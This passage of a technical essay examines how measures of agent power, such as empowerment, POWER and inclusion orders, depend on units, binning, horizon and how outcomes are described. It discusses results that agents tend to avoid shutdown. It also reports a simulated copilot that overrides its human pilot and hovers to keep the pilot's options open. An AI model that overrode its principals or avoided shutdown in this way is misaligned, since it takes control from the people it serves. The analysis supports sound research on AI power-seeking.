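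The number of controllable dimensions thus remains well defined as the noise vanishes, and it doesn't depend on the units or on any other smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Control theory already uses such numbers to describe what a controller can influence and observe. But they are crude, because a dimension that the agent can barely affect counts as much as one it controls over a wide range. They also give many states the same value. For example, a pendulum has only two dimensions, and a motor that can act over time usually gives some control over both.

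When two states have the same number of controllable dimensions, the difference between their scores in bits also approaches a fixed value as the noise shrinks. For example, if the agent controls one dimension in each state, with signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 3, the scores are 2 bits and 1 bit, a difference of 1. As the noise shrinks, both scores grow, but their difference approaches ½ log₂(15/3), or about 1.16 bits. This limit gives a finer comparison than counting dimensions and doesn't depend on the overall amount of noise, though it can still depend on how the noise is divided among the coordinates.

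### Equal noise in unequal units

The simplest assumption is that every coordinate has the same amount of noise. In the pendulum simulation by Jung and his co-authors, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for both the angle, in radians, and the angular velocity, in radians per second. Treating these as equal amounts is arbitrary because the two quantities have different units. If they had recorded the angle in degrees and kept the number 0.1, the noise in the angle would have been about 57 times smaller, while the noise in the velocity would not have changed.

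Equal noise in several coordinates can give them very different resolutions. In their simulated bicycle, the noise in each of four coordinates had a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is around 15% of the lean angle at which the bicycle counts as having fallen but only 0.5% of the highest roll rate the model allows.

Changing the unit of one variable can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose the agent controls only position in the first state, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, and only speed in the second, with a ratio of 3. The first state leads by 2 bits to 1. Switching speed from centimetres to millimetres per second makes its values ten times larger. If the assumed noise keeps its old numerical value, the ratio for speed rises from 3 to 300, and the second state leads by 4.12 bits to 2. Reducing the noise does not remove the reversal. As the noise shrinks, the first state's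 lead approaches 1.16 bits in the original units, but in the new units it falls behind by an amount approaching 2.16 bits.

The dependence is weaker if the agent controls all the coordinates in both states. When the noise is small, a change of units then adds the same number of bits to each state, so the difference in bits between them stays the same. A nonlinear change, such as recording the logarithm of a speed, can alter this difference because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

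Measuring the noise removes the problem, because a sensor's known error is rescaled along with the unit. Salge and colleagues show how to handle noise that differs between sensors or is correlated across them by converting it to equal, independent noise. This requires knowing the actual pattern of errors. An engineer can estimate that pattern for a physical sensor, but an analyst who chooses variables to describe a person or a company may have no sensor to test.

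### Rounding

A modeller can make a continuous quantity finite by dividing it into bins and treating all values in a bin as the same outcome. Salge and his co-authors show that this can make empowerment differ between positions that offer the same moves. An agent on an endless line can move 0.2 to either side or stay still, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can reach 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7. The first rounds to 1 and the others to 2, so the agent has two possible outcomes and one bit of empowerment. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which all round to 1, so it has zero bits.

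The line and the agent's moves are the same at every position, so the difference in bits comes from the rounding. If the model always rounded down instead, position 1.0 would have one bit and position 1.5 would have none. The boundaries between bins act like the light barriers in the corridor, but they exist only in the model. If the agent's sensor did report only whole numbers, the difference would be real.

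Smaller bins solve the problem in this example. With bins 0.1 wide, the agent always has three distinguishable outcomes, so every position scores 1.585 bits. In more complicated systems, very small bins tend to give every action sequence its own outcome, so every state gets the maximum score again. Very small bins also require a lot of data, because when a modeller estimates probabilities from samples and most bins contain only one or two, chance differences can look like control.

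Choosing bin widths so that each bin contains about the same number of samples makes better use of the data than equal widths do. But the modeller has to use the same bins for every state, because scores calculated with different bins aren't comparable.

*Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) lists artefacts from arbitrary bins among the drawbacks of binning and describes an alternative that assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. This alternative has no bin boundaries, so positions 1.0 and 1.5 get the same score if the noise is equally strong along the whole line. The modeller must still choose the width of the noise. The faster version of the calculation, which treats the system as approximately linear, also blurs sudden changes in what an agent can do, such as when it comes within reach of a box it can push.

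POWER also depends on the chosen resolution. Suppose a patient robot can settle anywhere on a stretch of track, and the modeller divides the track into bins with independent rewards. If the robot can reach ten bins, its POWER is about 10/11, or 0.91. On a track half as long, it can reach five, and its POWER is about 0.83. With bins a tenth as wide, the values are 0.99 and 0.98. The longer track still gives higher POWER, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the bins narrow, whereas the gap in noise-free empowerment stays at one bit. Rewards that vary smoothly along the track would keep the POWER gap from vanishing, but the modeller would then have to decide how far apart two positions must be before their rewards can differ much.

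## Time horizon and discounting

A modeller who has settled the states, actions and resolution still has to choose how far ahead to look, and that choice alone can reverse a ranking of states by power. Suppose an agent in state A can move to any of four end states, which it can never leave. From state B it can move to either of two rooms, and each room leads to four end states of its own. The agent can reach eight end states from B and only four from A, but reaching one from B takes two moves instead of one.

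### A reversal with three crossing points

With a one-step horizon, A has four possible outcomes and B has two, so A has 2 bits of empowerment and B has 1. With two steps, A still has 2 bits, because nothing changes once the agent has reached an end state, but B has eight outcomes, or 3 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore choose A with a one-step horizon and B with a two-step horizon.

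POWER reverses as well. With independent uniform rewards, A's POWER is 4/5, or 0.8, whatever γ is, just as for a room with four exits in the shutdown example. From B, the agent spends one step in a room first. It chooses the room with the larger value of

(1−γ) × the room's own reward + γ × the best reward among its four end states

and B's POWER is the average of that larger value. When γ is close to 0, only the rooms' own rewards matter, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. When γ is close to 1, only the end states matter, and the best of eight draws averages 8/9. B overtakes A when γ is about 0.735, an effective horizon of just under four steps.

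The discounted version of empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* has a different crossing point. Ji and colleagues observe the agent at a random stopping time. With probability 1−γ, this time comes before the agent's first move, and the observation gives no information about its choices. Otherwise, an agent that started in A is in one of four end states, which gives 2 bits, so A scores 2γ bits. An agent that started in B is in a room with probability γ(1−γ), which gives 1 bit, and in an end state with probability γ², which gives 3 bits. B therefore scores γ + 2γ² bits, which exceeds A's score when γ is above 0.5.

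| γ | Discounted empowerment of A | Discounted empowerment of B | POWER of A | POWER of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 bits | 1.32 bits | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 bits | 2.52 bits | 0.80 | 0.85 |

In the middle row, the two measures use the same discount factor γ but rank states A and B differently. Doubling the number of end states from four to eight always adds one bit, but it raises the average best reward only from 0.80 to 0.89, so POWER requires a longer horizon for the extra outcomes to make up for the delay.

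The discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. A modeller who halves the step has to replace γ with its square root to keep the same horizon in seconds, so 0.735 would become about 0.857.

### Horizons that are too long

Looking further ahead doesn't always give a more informative answer. In the five-cell corridor, empowerment at successive horizons is as follows, in bits:

| Steps | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
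|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.585 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The centre scores higher than every other cell only at two steps. From four steps on, the robot can get from any cell to any other, so the measure saturates and all cells tie at log₂ 5.

A larger example is a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay still. Salge and colleagues map each cell's score at several horizons. At one step, the score depends only on which walls touch the agent's own cell, so an agent sealed in a small room can score the same as one in an open field. At five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells), and the map shows which parts of the maze are well connected. At 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells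 from anywhere, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

Differences in POWER between cells shrink as γ approaches 1, but they do not disappear. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, the two ends of the corridor can therefore differ from the centre by at most 0.02. Cell 2 still has more POWER than cell 1 at every γ below 1, because the robot can reach every cell from cell 2 in one move that it can reach from cell 1 in one move. An agent that maximised POWER exactly would still leave the end cell, but a small error in its estimates could hide the difference.

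Both kinds of levelling depend on the agent being able to undo its moves. A and B never level out, because an agent that has entered one end state can't go back and try another.

A score can also fail to converge as the horizon n grows. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, however large n is. The same happens with a shuttle bus that must alternate between a depot and any one of three stations. From the depot, it can be at any of the three stations after an odd number of trips but only at the depot after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1.585 bits and zero. The pattern is reversed at a station, so the depot ranks above the stations at odd horizons and below them at even ones. By contrast, with independent uniform rewards, the depot's POWER stays above the stations' at every γ below 1, and both approach 0.625 as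 γ approaches 1.

### Short horizons as a substitute for long ones

Researchers often want to use a short horizon because the calculation takes less computation and an agent can do it knowing only its immediate surroundings. Whether the result is also informative about the longer term depends on the environment.

In the maze, Salge and colleagues report that cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells, including those beyond the horizon. In the corridor, two-step empowerment follows this relationship exactly. The average distance to the other cells is 1.5 moves from the centre, 1.75 from cells 2 and 4, and 2.5 from the ends, and two-step empowerment ranks the cells in the same order, with the centre highest. One-step and three-step empowerment leave the inner cells tied. Four-step empowerment, whose horizon covers the whole corridor, is the same for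 every cell, so it reveals less about the layout than two-step empowerment does.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv studied this relationship more generally in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008). They treated a world as a network of states linked by actions, and compared each state's empowerment with its closeness centrality, which is high when few actions are needed to get between that state and the others. According to Salge and colleagues, the two measures were related both in a grid with a pushable box and in random networks where a few states have very many links. An agent could then use empowerment, which it can calculate locally, to estimate closeness centrality, which depends on the whole network.

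The relationship broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. In the original box experiment, a robot six or more moves away can't touch the box within five steps, so its score is the same as if there were no box. Neither its score nor those of the surrounding cells indicate which way to go. Salge and colleagues suggest that the substitution may need a world whose structure is much the same throughout, and they leave open how to characterise the worlds where it works. Like the distant box, State B would mislead a one-step measure, because the eight end states lie just beyond the horizon and nothing about the two rooms indicates how many exits they have.

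An agent can partly compensate for a short horizon in its measure by planning further ahead. Ji and colleagues define an empowerment-seeking agent as one that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over the states it visits. Such an agent has two horizons, one in the measure and one for its plans. A robot with a five-step measure and a twenty-step plan would walk to the distant box, because it could calculate that the cells there score higher. But it would need a model of those cells, and avoiding the need for one is part of the reason for using a short horizon.

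In one of their experiments, Ji and colleagues set both discount factors to 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of a hundred steps. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a 5-by-5 grid, where it needed a key to enter some cells. It went to the top of the hallway, picked up the key and returned to the centre. Being at the centre had a higher score with the key than without it, and the agent planned far enough ahead to make the detour.

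### Doors and hitting times

The same researchers also tested how the discount factor changes which places score highest. They used two 8-by-8 grids, each divided by a wall with one opening, which was central in one grid and in a corner in the other.

With γ at 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, the central opening scored highest in the first grid, but the middle of each half scored highest in the second. With γ at 0.95, or about twenty steps, the opening scored highest in both. The scores are lower bounds, because Ji and colleagues searched only a sample of the possible policies, but the change is what one would expect from the geometry. Over two steps, the score depends on how many neighbouring cells are free, and a corner has few. Over twenty steps, an agent at the opening can enter either half immediately, while an agent in the middle of one half must first reach the opening to enter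 the other.

Ji and colleagues interpret this in terms of hitting times, meaning how long an agent takes to reach a given state. Imagine that the agent makes repeated attempts from the same starting state. In each attempt it follows one skill until a random stopping time, and the attempt succeeds if it stops in the target state. If the agent picks a new skill at random each time, the expected number of attempts is 1/p(target). If it uses the same skill z every time, the expected number is 1/p(target | z). Empowerment is then the largest achievable average of

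log (expected attempts with random skills) − log (expected attempts with skill z)

where the average covers the skills and the states in which they stop.

From state A, for example, an agent that always heads for one end state stops there with probability γ, so it needs 1/γ attempts on average. An agent that picks among the four at random needs 4/γ. Committing to one end state cuts the number of attempts by a factor of four, which is 2 bits. If the agent stops before moving, commitment makes no difference, which is 0 bits. The weighted average is 2γ bits, as before.

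This helps to explain why a door can score highly, because an agent there gains a lot by committing to one side. But the formula is mutual information rewritten and holds for every state, so the evidence that doors score highest comes from the grids. The formula also still depends on the choice of horizon, since it counts attempts and γ determines how long an attempt typically lasts.

Ji and colleagues also define a version in which the agent picks a new skill wherever it stops, instead of being returned to the start. They prove that this version measures how much the first skill shortens the agent's distance in time to future states. The openings also scored highly on this version. It has a second discount factor, β, which applies to successive skills, so the modeller must choose two timescales instead of one.

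### Rankings that hold at every discount factor

Some comparisons of POWER don't depend on γ. Each way an agent could behave from a state gives a schedule of how much discounted time it would spend in every state of the model. Turner and colleagues treat the set of these schedules as the agent's options. They prove that if the options at state s contain a copy of those at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, whatever γ is. As Thorstad explains, the copy may involve different states, as long as some relabelling of the states makes the schedules match.

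As in the shutdown result, "most" refers to the shuffled versions of the rewards. The proof pairs each version in which s′ has more POWER with one in which s has more, obtained by swapping the rewards according to the relabelling. If the rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, s always has at least as much POWER as s′, so the "most" qualifier is not needed.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two small rooms. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. With independent uniform rewards, a state in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The matching state on the left has a POWER that falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to about 0.58 when γ is near 1, and is never higher than that of the right-hand state.

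A and B don't meet the condition, because the schedules include timing. An agent at A always reaches its final state in one move, while an agent at B always spends one step in a room first. Renaming the states can't remove that step, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other, and the theorem doesn't rank A and B. If a corridor delayed A's agent for one step before its four end states, B's options would contain a copy of A's, and B would have at least as much POWER at every γ.

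Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. This theorem considers only the end states. B's eight end states contain a copy of A's four, so B ranks higher. Because POWER changes smoothly with γ, a strict long-run lead also holds for every γ sufficiently close to 1.

The γ above which B has more POWER than A depends on how rewards are distributed. With uniform rewards, it is 0.735. If each state instead has a very small chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise has none, two rewards almost never occur together, so POWER is roughly proportional to the number of states that could hold the reward, weighted by how long the agent could spend there. A's total is then 4 and B's is 2(1−γ) + 8γ, so B leads once γ exceeds 1/3. An analyst who knows that an agent's γ is 0.6 can't say whether A or B has more POWER without deciding how its rewards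 are distributed.

The earlier result that agents tend to avoid shutdown is also about long-run average reward. When γ is 0, an agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, shutdown is then as likely to be best as any other single next state.

The theorem that holds for every γ would be especially useful to a forecaster who doesn't know how far ahead a future agent will look, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that its condition is hard to satisfy. The theorem also doesn't prevent state splitting from affecting its result, since a large enough version of Thorstad's Dreamland meets the condition at every γ.

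### Does a long enough horizon settle the matter?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the differences between goals matter less as the time horizon grows. He claims that over a long enough period, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals begin the same way, by gathering knowledge, wealth, health and influence, and that empowerment estimates the value of this common path. He concludes that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, because it could aim to keep people empowered over the long term.

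Stephen Zhao, who had considered a research project on human empowerment, objected that the result depends on how empowerment is formulated. He cited *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020), in which an AI copilot helps a human pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When the copilot's objective gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing reduces the pilot's options.

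Cannell replied that hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, a longer horizon would favour landing safely. He had also described a supporting experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an artificial assistant tried to preserve another agent's choices in a maze. The assistant blocked the entrance to a tunnel when its horizon was short, because an agent inside has few options. When it looked further ahead, it moved aside and let the other agent reach the reward at the far end.

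Zhao answered that someone still has to choose the cutoff. The AI is short-sighted if the cutoff is too short, and never lets people spend their money if it is too long, because saved money keeps more options open. A fixed number of years creates odd cases near the boundary, and he thought a cutoff that adapts to the situation would be hard to design.

A small change in a fixed time horizon can reverse an assessment of power. If a savings account is locked for five years, an AI that measures a person's options four years ahead would count a deposit as a pure loss, while one that looks five years ahead would count it as a gain. After a year, the first AI would also count the deposit as a gain, because the account would then be four years from opening. A discount factor γ would make the cutoff less sharp, but someone would still have to choose its value.

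Cannell conceded that empowerment is a good guide only to the long-term part of what people want, for some reasonable definition of "long term", and that an AI would need a separate model of short-term enjoyment. He thought many apparent sacrifices of empowerment are really exchanges, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends and gains socially. But he accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real sacrifice.

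He also suggested that mortality limits how far ahead a person's empowerment can extend, though this doesn't determine which horizon to use within that limit. The original definition considers only what the person can sense after n steps, so a horizon beyond the person's death would give every present situation a score of zero.

The small examples also raise a doubt about the convergence itself. Suppose an agent can go to either A or B and cares only about the long run. With independent rewards, the best of the twelve end states is among B's eight for two-thirds of reward functions. For the other third, A is better, and a longer horizon doesn't change that. In the corridor, a long horizon makes empowerment equal everywhere, but each goal still has its own best cell. These toy examples can't refute Cannell's claim, which concerns complex, realistic environments where money and knowledge remain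 useful for many purposes. But in both examples, different goals still favour different states even at the longest horizon, so any convergence in the real world would have to come from something else about the environment, such as resources that serve many goals.

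## Why neutral counting conflicts with refinement

When a modeller splits an outcome into several that the agent can choose among, any measure of power either allows some rankings to change or lacks another property that people usually want from such a measure. The reversals so far come from particular measures, but a different formula would not avoid this trade-off.

The argument for this is simple and requires only a world without chance, where a situation is a list of outcomes and the agent can bring about any one of them.

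### Four premises

1. Neutrality: no outcome counts for more than another. If the modeller swaps some outcomes for others in both situations, the comparison comes out the same.
2. Monotonicity: being able to choose among more outcomes is more power, so adding an outcome to a situation always raises its rank.
3. Refinement invariance: describing an outcome more finely changes no ranking.
4. Completeness: for any two situations, either one ranks above the other or they tie.

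The argument also assumes that rankings chain together. If S ranks above T, and T ties with U, then S ranks above U.

In the earlier fork, the left path leads only to shutdown and the right path leads to a choice of three end states, p, q and r. If having only shutdown ranked above having only p, then by neutrality p would also have to rank above shutdown, because swapping the two outcomes reverses the comparison. So neither ranks higher, and by completeness they tie. By monotonicity, a choice among p, q and r ranks above p alone. The right path therefore gives more power than the left.

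Now the modeller records which of nine messages the agent leaves as it shuts down. Swapping p, q and r with three of the messages shows, as before, that a choice among p, q and r ties with a choice among those three messages. By monotonicity, a choice among all nine messages ranks higher. The left path now gives more power than the right. But the modeller has only described shutdown in more detail, so by refinement invariance the ranking should not have changed, and the four premises cannot all hold.

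The agent has to control the split. If chance picks the message, the agent's list of options doesn't grow and the argument doesn't start.

Any measure that gives each situation a single number satisfies completeness. In this simple setting, empowerment and POWER with independent rewards also satisfy neutrality and monotonicity, so both must violate refinement invariance. POWER does so in the shutdown example, where it jumps from 1/2 to 9/10.

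Political philosophers know the core of this argument as an objection to measuring liberty. *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (Garnett 2007) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that anyone can make one set of liberties as numerous as another by listing its members more specifically. For example, the liberty to seek public office divides into as many smaller liberties as one cares to distinguish.

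Any three of the premises can hold together, so giving up one is enough:

| Premise given up | A ranking that keeps the other three | Proposals that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Add up a weight for each outcome, and share the weight among the parts of a split outcome | Weighting goals by simplicity, or states by what people value |
| Monotonicity | Treat all situations as tied | None of the measures of power discussed here |
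| Refinement invariance | Count the outcomes on one fixed list | Empowerment, POWER, and Turner's appeal to the agent's interface |
| Completeness | Rank one situation above another only if it offers all the same outcomes and more | Tarsney's ranking by inclusion |

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Someone might suspect that the neutrality premise, which covers lists of any length, already assumes that power is a matter of counting. But counting also follows from premises that seem to assume less. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, a paper in welfare economics, rank finite sets of options by the freedom they offer. They use three axioms:

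- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets that contain a single option tie.
- Strict monotonicity: a set of two options ranks above either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is the ranking by number of options. For example, {a} ties with {c} by the no-choice axiom. Adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, so {b, c} ties with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} then ties with {c, d}, although they share no options. Repeating such steps makes all sets of equal size tie. Strict monotonicity and independence then put larger sets above smaller ones. For example, {a, b} ranks above {a}, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}.

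The no-choice axiom is neutrality for single outcomes, and independence extends it to longer lists. Completeness follows from the axioms, so it does not have to be assumed separately.

Pattanaik and Xu's summary describes the result as the "naive principle of simply counting" the available options. Their main counterexample, which Garnett discusses at length in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, concerns nearly identical options. A traveller who can take a blue car or a train seems to have more freedom than one who can take a blue car or a red car. But the axioms rank the two sets equally, because the train alone ties with the red car alone, and adding the blue car to both preserves the tie. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes Pattanaik and Xu as attributing the problem to the independence axiom, because it ignores how close the alternatives are to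 each other.

Splitting shutdown into nine messages produces this kind of option. The messages are nearly identical ways to shut down, but counting them separately gives nine reasons to go left.

### Equal weights in probability

Probability theory has a similar problem. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities should have equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) recalls John Maynard Keynes's example of a man known only to come from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability that he comes from France is 1/3, but it becomes 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are listed together as the British Isles. Norton finds the same structure in all the paradoxes of indifference: redescribing the cases, typically by merging or splitting them, and then reapplying the principle gives a different answer.

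POWER directly applies the principle of indifference to an agent's goals by drawing every end state's reward independently from one distribution. This is why splitting shutdown makes the left path more likely to be best.

Keynes tried to stop people applying the principle to descriptions that differ by a split or a merger. This corresponds to the remedy of limiting refinement. Norton thinks it far-fetched that one description should be privileged, and he asks whether the paradox returns for someone who doesn't know which one is. A forecaster is in that position if they don't know how many shutdown states a future agent's interface will distinguish.

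Norton's solution is to keep the principle of indifference and stop representing complete ignorance by probabilities. Every claim that could be either true or false gets the same degree of belief, so "Ireland" gets as much as "the British Isles".

The counterpart for power is to give up monotonicity, but the resulting measure distinguishes almost no situations. Shutdown alone ties with p alone, and after the split this becomes a tie between nine outcomes and one. Repeating the argument makes all situations tie, except possibly one in which the agent can bring about every outcome on the list. Weakening monotonicity, so that extra outcomes never reduce power but need not increase it, has the same result. The measure would give a prisoner in a locked cell the same score as almost anyone outside, although such ties may be a fair description of complete ignorance.

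In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller prove more generally that a method of probabilistic reasoning can do little more than logical deduction if it ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers in every representation. As a compromise, they propose requiring the same answers only under a restricted class of changes of representation. That class might include replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but would exclude replacing "red" with "sparrow".

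### Is a finer description the same situation?

Refinement invariance is plausible only if the situation stays the same when the description changes. If engineers give the agent a screen on which it can leave messages, it gains an ability, and its rank may reasonably rise. If the agent could always leave messages and the modeller has just started recording them, only the description has changed.

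A defender of counting can reply that the old model left out eight things the agent could do, so the new ranking corrects a mistake. This is a reasonable reply to a single split, but the end states on the right can split too. If the agent can enter each of them in any of four postures, the right path has twelve outcomes to the left path's nine and ranks higher again. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whom Garnett quotes in the 2007 paper, wrote that possibilities of action are "not discrete entities like apples".

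The defender also cannot settle the matter by using the most detailed description available, because that description would act much like an action log, and very different situations would tie.

Garnett argues that a quantity of liberty makes sense only if ignorance and lack of skill count as limits on it. On the simplest account of this kind, a person is free to do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. Dividing a bull's-eye into smaller regions then adds no freedom for a darts player who can hit it but can't aim at a particular spot inside it. Noise has a similar effect on empowerment. But lack of skill prevents gains only from splits that an agent can't control, and the agent at the fork can choose its message exactly.

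Neutral counting conflicts with refinement when outcomes split unevenly. If every outcome splits into the same number of parts, all the counts grow by the same factor and their order stays the same. A modeller could therefore keep counting by always splitting evenly, but would first need to know how large each outcome is. The philosopher Ian Carter, whose view Garnett describes, measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make. An option similar to those a person already has typically adds less to this measure than a very different one. The measure keeps a form of counting but gives up neutrality, because some outcomes on the original list can count for more than others.

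Turner's appeal to the interface limits refinement in another way, but it fixes the list for only one built agent at a time.

### Must all outcomes count alike?

The usual argument for neutrality is that a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to give one outcome more weight than another. Garnett lists several further reasons for governments to be neutral, including that officials can be wrong about which options are valuable.

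But neutral counting gives every entry on a list equal weight, so its result depends on how the list divides the outcomes. If all twelve end states are listed separately, the nine shutdown messages together get three times the weight of the three states on the right. If shutdown is listed as one entry, it gets a third of their weight. Each weighting is neutral only with respect to its own list. The economist Robert Sugden raises a similar objection to measures of liberty, arguing that even a pure count presupposes some view of what is valuable.

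Sometimes unequal weights seem plainly right. Klemisch-Ahlert doubts that a person whose only option brings starvation and severe restrictions has as much freedom as a person whose only option brings adequate food and basic liberties. She shows that the no-choice axiom makes the weights equal. Without it, a ranking can give each option any positive weight and still satisfy strict monotonicity and independence.

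Fixed weights work for the shutdown messages, since each can have a ninth of the weight of shutdown, but they don't work as well for the cars. If each car had half the weight of the train, the two cars together would count for as much as the train. But a traveller with only the blue car would then count as having half the freedom of a traveller with only the train, although neither has any choice. The discount should apply only when both cars are available, so it has to depend on how similar the available options are.

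A measure based on similarity can still treat all single outcomes as tied, but it is not neutral for longer lists, because swapping the red car for the train changes the result. Garnett shows the appeal of such measures with the example of a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but issues licences in many slightly different fonts and layouts, so that its citizens have many marriage options but very little variety.

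Someone still has to decide which outcomes are similar. Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space and lets a new option add freedom only if it lies outside the range that the existing ones span. This requires choosing the dimensions of the space. It also gives up monotonicity, since adding a 20-degree setting to a thermostat with settings of 15 and 25 degrees would not increase freedom.

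Garnett takes the problem of variety seriously but still defends a pure count as one component of a neutral measure. For a forecaster, the case for neutrality is weaker than it first appears. A forecaster who does not know an agent's goals has a reason not to favour shutdown over p, but this ignorance does not justify treating "shutdown with message 4" as equal to p.

### Must every pair be comparable?

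Completeness is easy to overlook because every numerical measure has it. Tarsney gives a reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on splitting. Suppose one of three outcomes will occur, partly by chance. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

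An agent that is happy with any outcome but one does better in the first situation, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome, than in the second, where it avoids it with probability 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the three outcomes does better in the second, where its chance of success is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Neutrality doesn't settle which situation gives more power, because each agent's exceptional outcome could be any of the three. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking can reliably predict which situation agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

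Giving up completeness removes the contradiction at the fork only if shutdown alone and p alone become incomparable. If a ranking treats them as tied, and also ties longer lists of equal length, the contradiction still follows. Ranking by inclusion avoids it because neither list contains the other, so neither path ranks above the other whether the model has one shutdown state or nine.

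## Ranking by inclusion instead of by number

The inclusion order compares what an agent could bring about in two situations without reducing either to a number. An agent's feasible set in a situation contains every probability distribution over futures that the agent can produce from there. One situation gives at least as much power as another if its feasible set contains the other's, and strictly more if it also contains something else. If neither set contains the other, the order leaves the pair unranked.

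In the five-cell corridor, a robot can reach cells 1 and 2 in one step from cell 1, and cells 1, 2 and 3 from cell 2. Cell 2 therefore ranks above cell 1, and by symmetry cell 4 ranks above cell 5. The other eight pairs are unranked. Even cell 3, the centre, does not rank above the end cells, because the robot can't get from it to cell 1 or cell 5 in one step. With two steps, cell 3 ranks above every other cell, and inclusion ranks six of the ten pairs. Empowerment ranks or ties all ten pairs at both horizons.

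When chance plays a part, the feasible set contains probability distributions as well as guaranteed outcomes. An agent can choose at random between two plans, so if it can produce two distributions, it can produce any mixture of them. With three outcomes, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners are the guaranteed outcomes, and a feasible set is a region of the triangle with no holes or dents.

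### What randomly generated agents choose

Tarsney asks which relations of this kind predict the choices of an agent whose goals nobody knows. His agents maximise expected utility, and they draw their utility functions from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- Regularity: the distribution rules out no region of possible utility functions.
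- Non-uniformity: the agent almost certainly values some outcomes more than others.

The utilities don't have to be independent or uniform, as they were in most of the POWER examples. An agent that is indifferent between two situations picks one at random. Tarsney proves the following about an agent that must choose between a situation S and a situation T:

| Relation | S ranks above T if | The agent chooses S |
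|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | S's feasible set contains all of T's and more | With probability above 1/2 |
| Interiority | T's feasible set lies strictly inside S's, away from its boundary | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | S's feasible set contains a relabelled copy of T's and more | With probability at least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of T's feasible set lies strictly inside S's | With probability above 1/2 |

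If S strictly includes T, S allows some distribution that T doesn't. Because T's feasible set is convex, a flat boundary can separate it from that extra distribution. This boundary corresponds to a utility function that gives the extra distribution higher expected utility than anything in T. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so by regularity some agents strictly prefer S. No agent strictly prefers T, because everything in T is also in S. For example, suppose S offers outcomes a and b, T offers only a, and utilities are independent and uniform. Half of all agents then strictly prefer S and the rest are indifferent, so if indifferent agents choose either option with equal probability, an agent chooses S with probability 3/4.

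If T lies in the interior of S, the agent strictly prefers S to T. It can take the best distribution in T and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which gives a distribution that is better and still in S.

The proof for permuted inclusion relies on symmetry. An agent is as likely to prefer a set of distributions to its relabelled copy as the other way round. Adding distributions to the copy can't make it less attractive, but it may not lead more agents to choose it either. In Tarsney's example, T gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. S offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so it contains T with the first two outcomes swapped, plus an extra option. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 still choose T, and the extra option only helps agents with the opposite preference, who would have chosen S anyway. Agents therefore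 remain evenly split between T and S.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases. An agent that is indifferent between T and its relabelled copy can do strictly better in S. Some agents that slightly prefer T to the copy can also do strictly better in S, and because they choose S, the overall comparison favours S.

The proofs for plain inclusion and interiority don't use symmetry, the condition that treats all listed outcomes alike, so they don't depend on counting outcomes.

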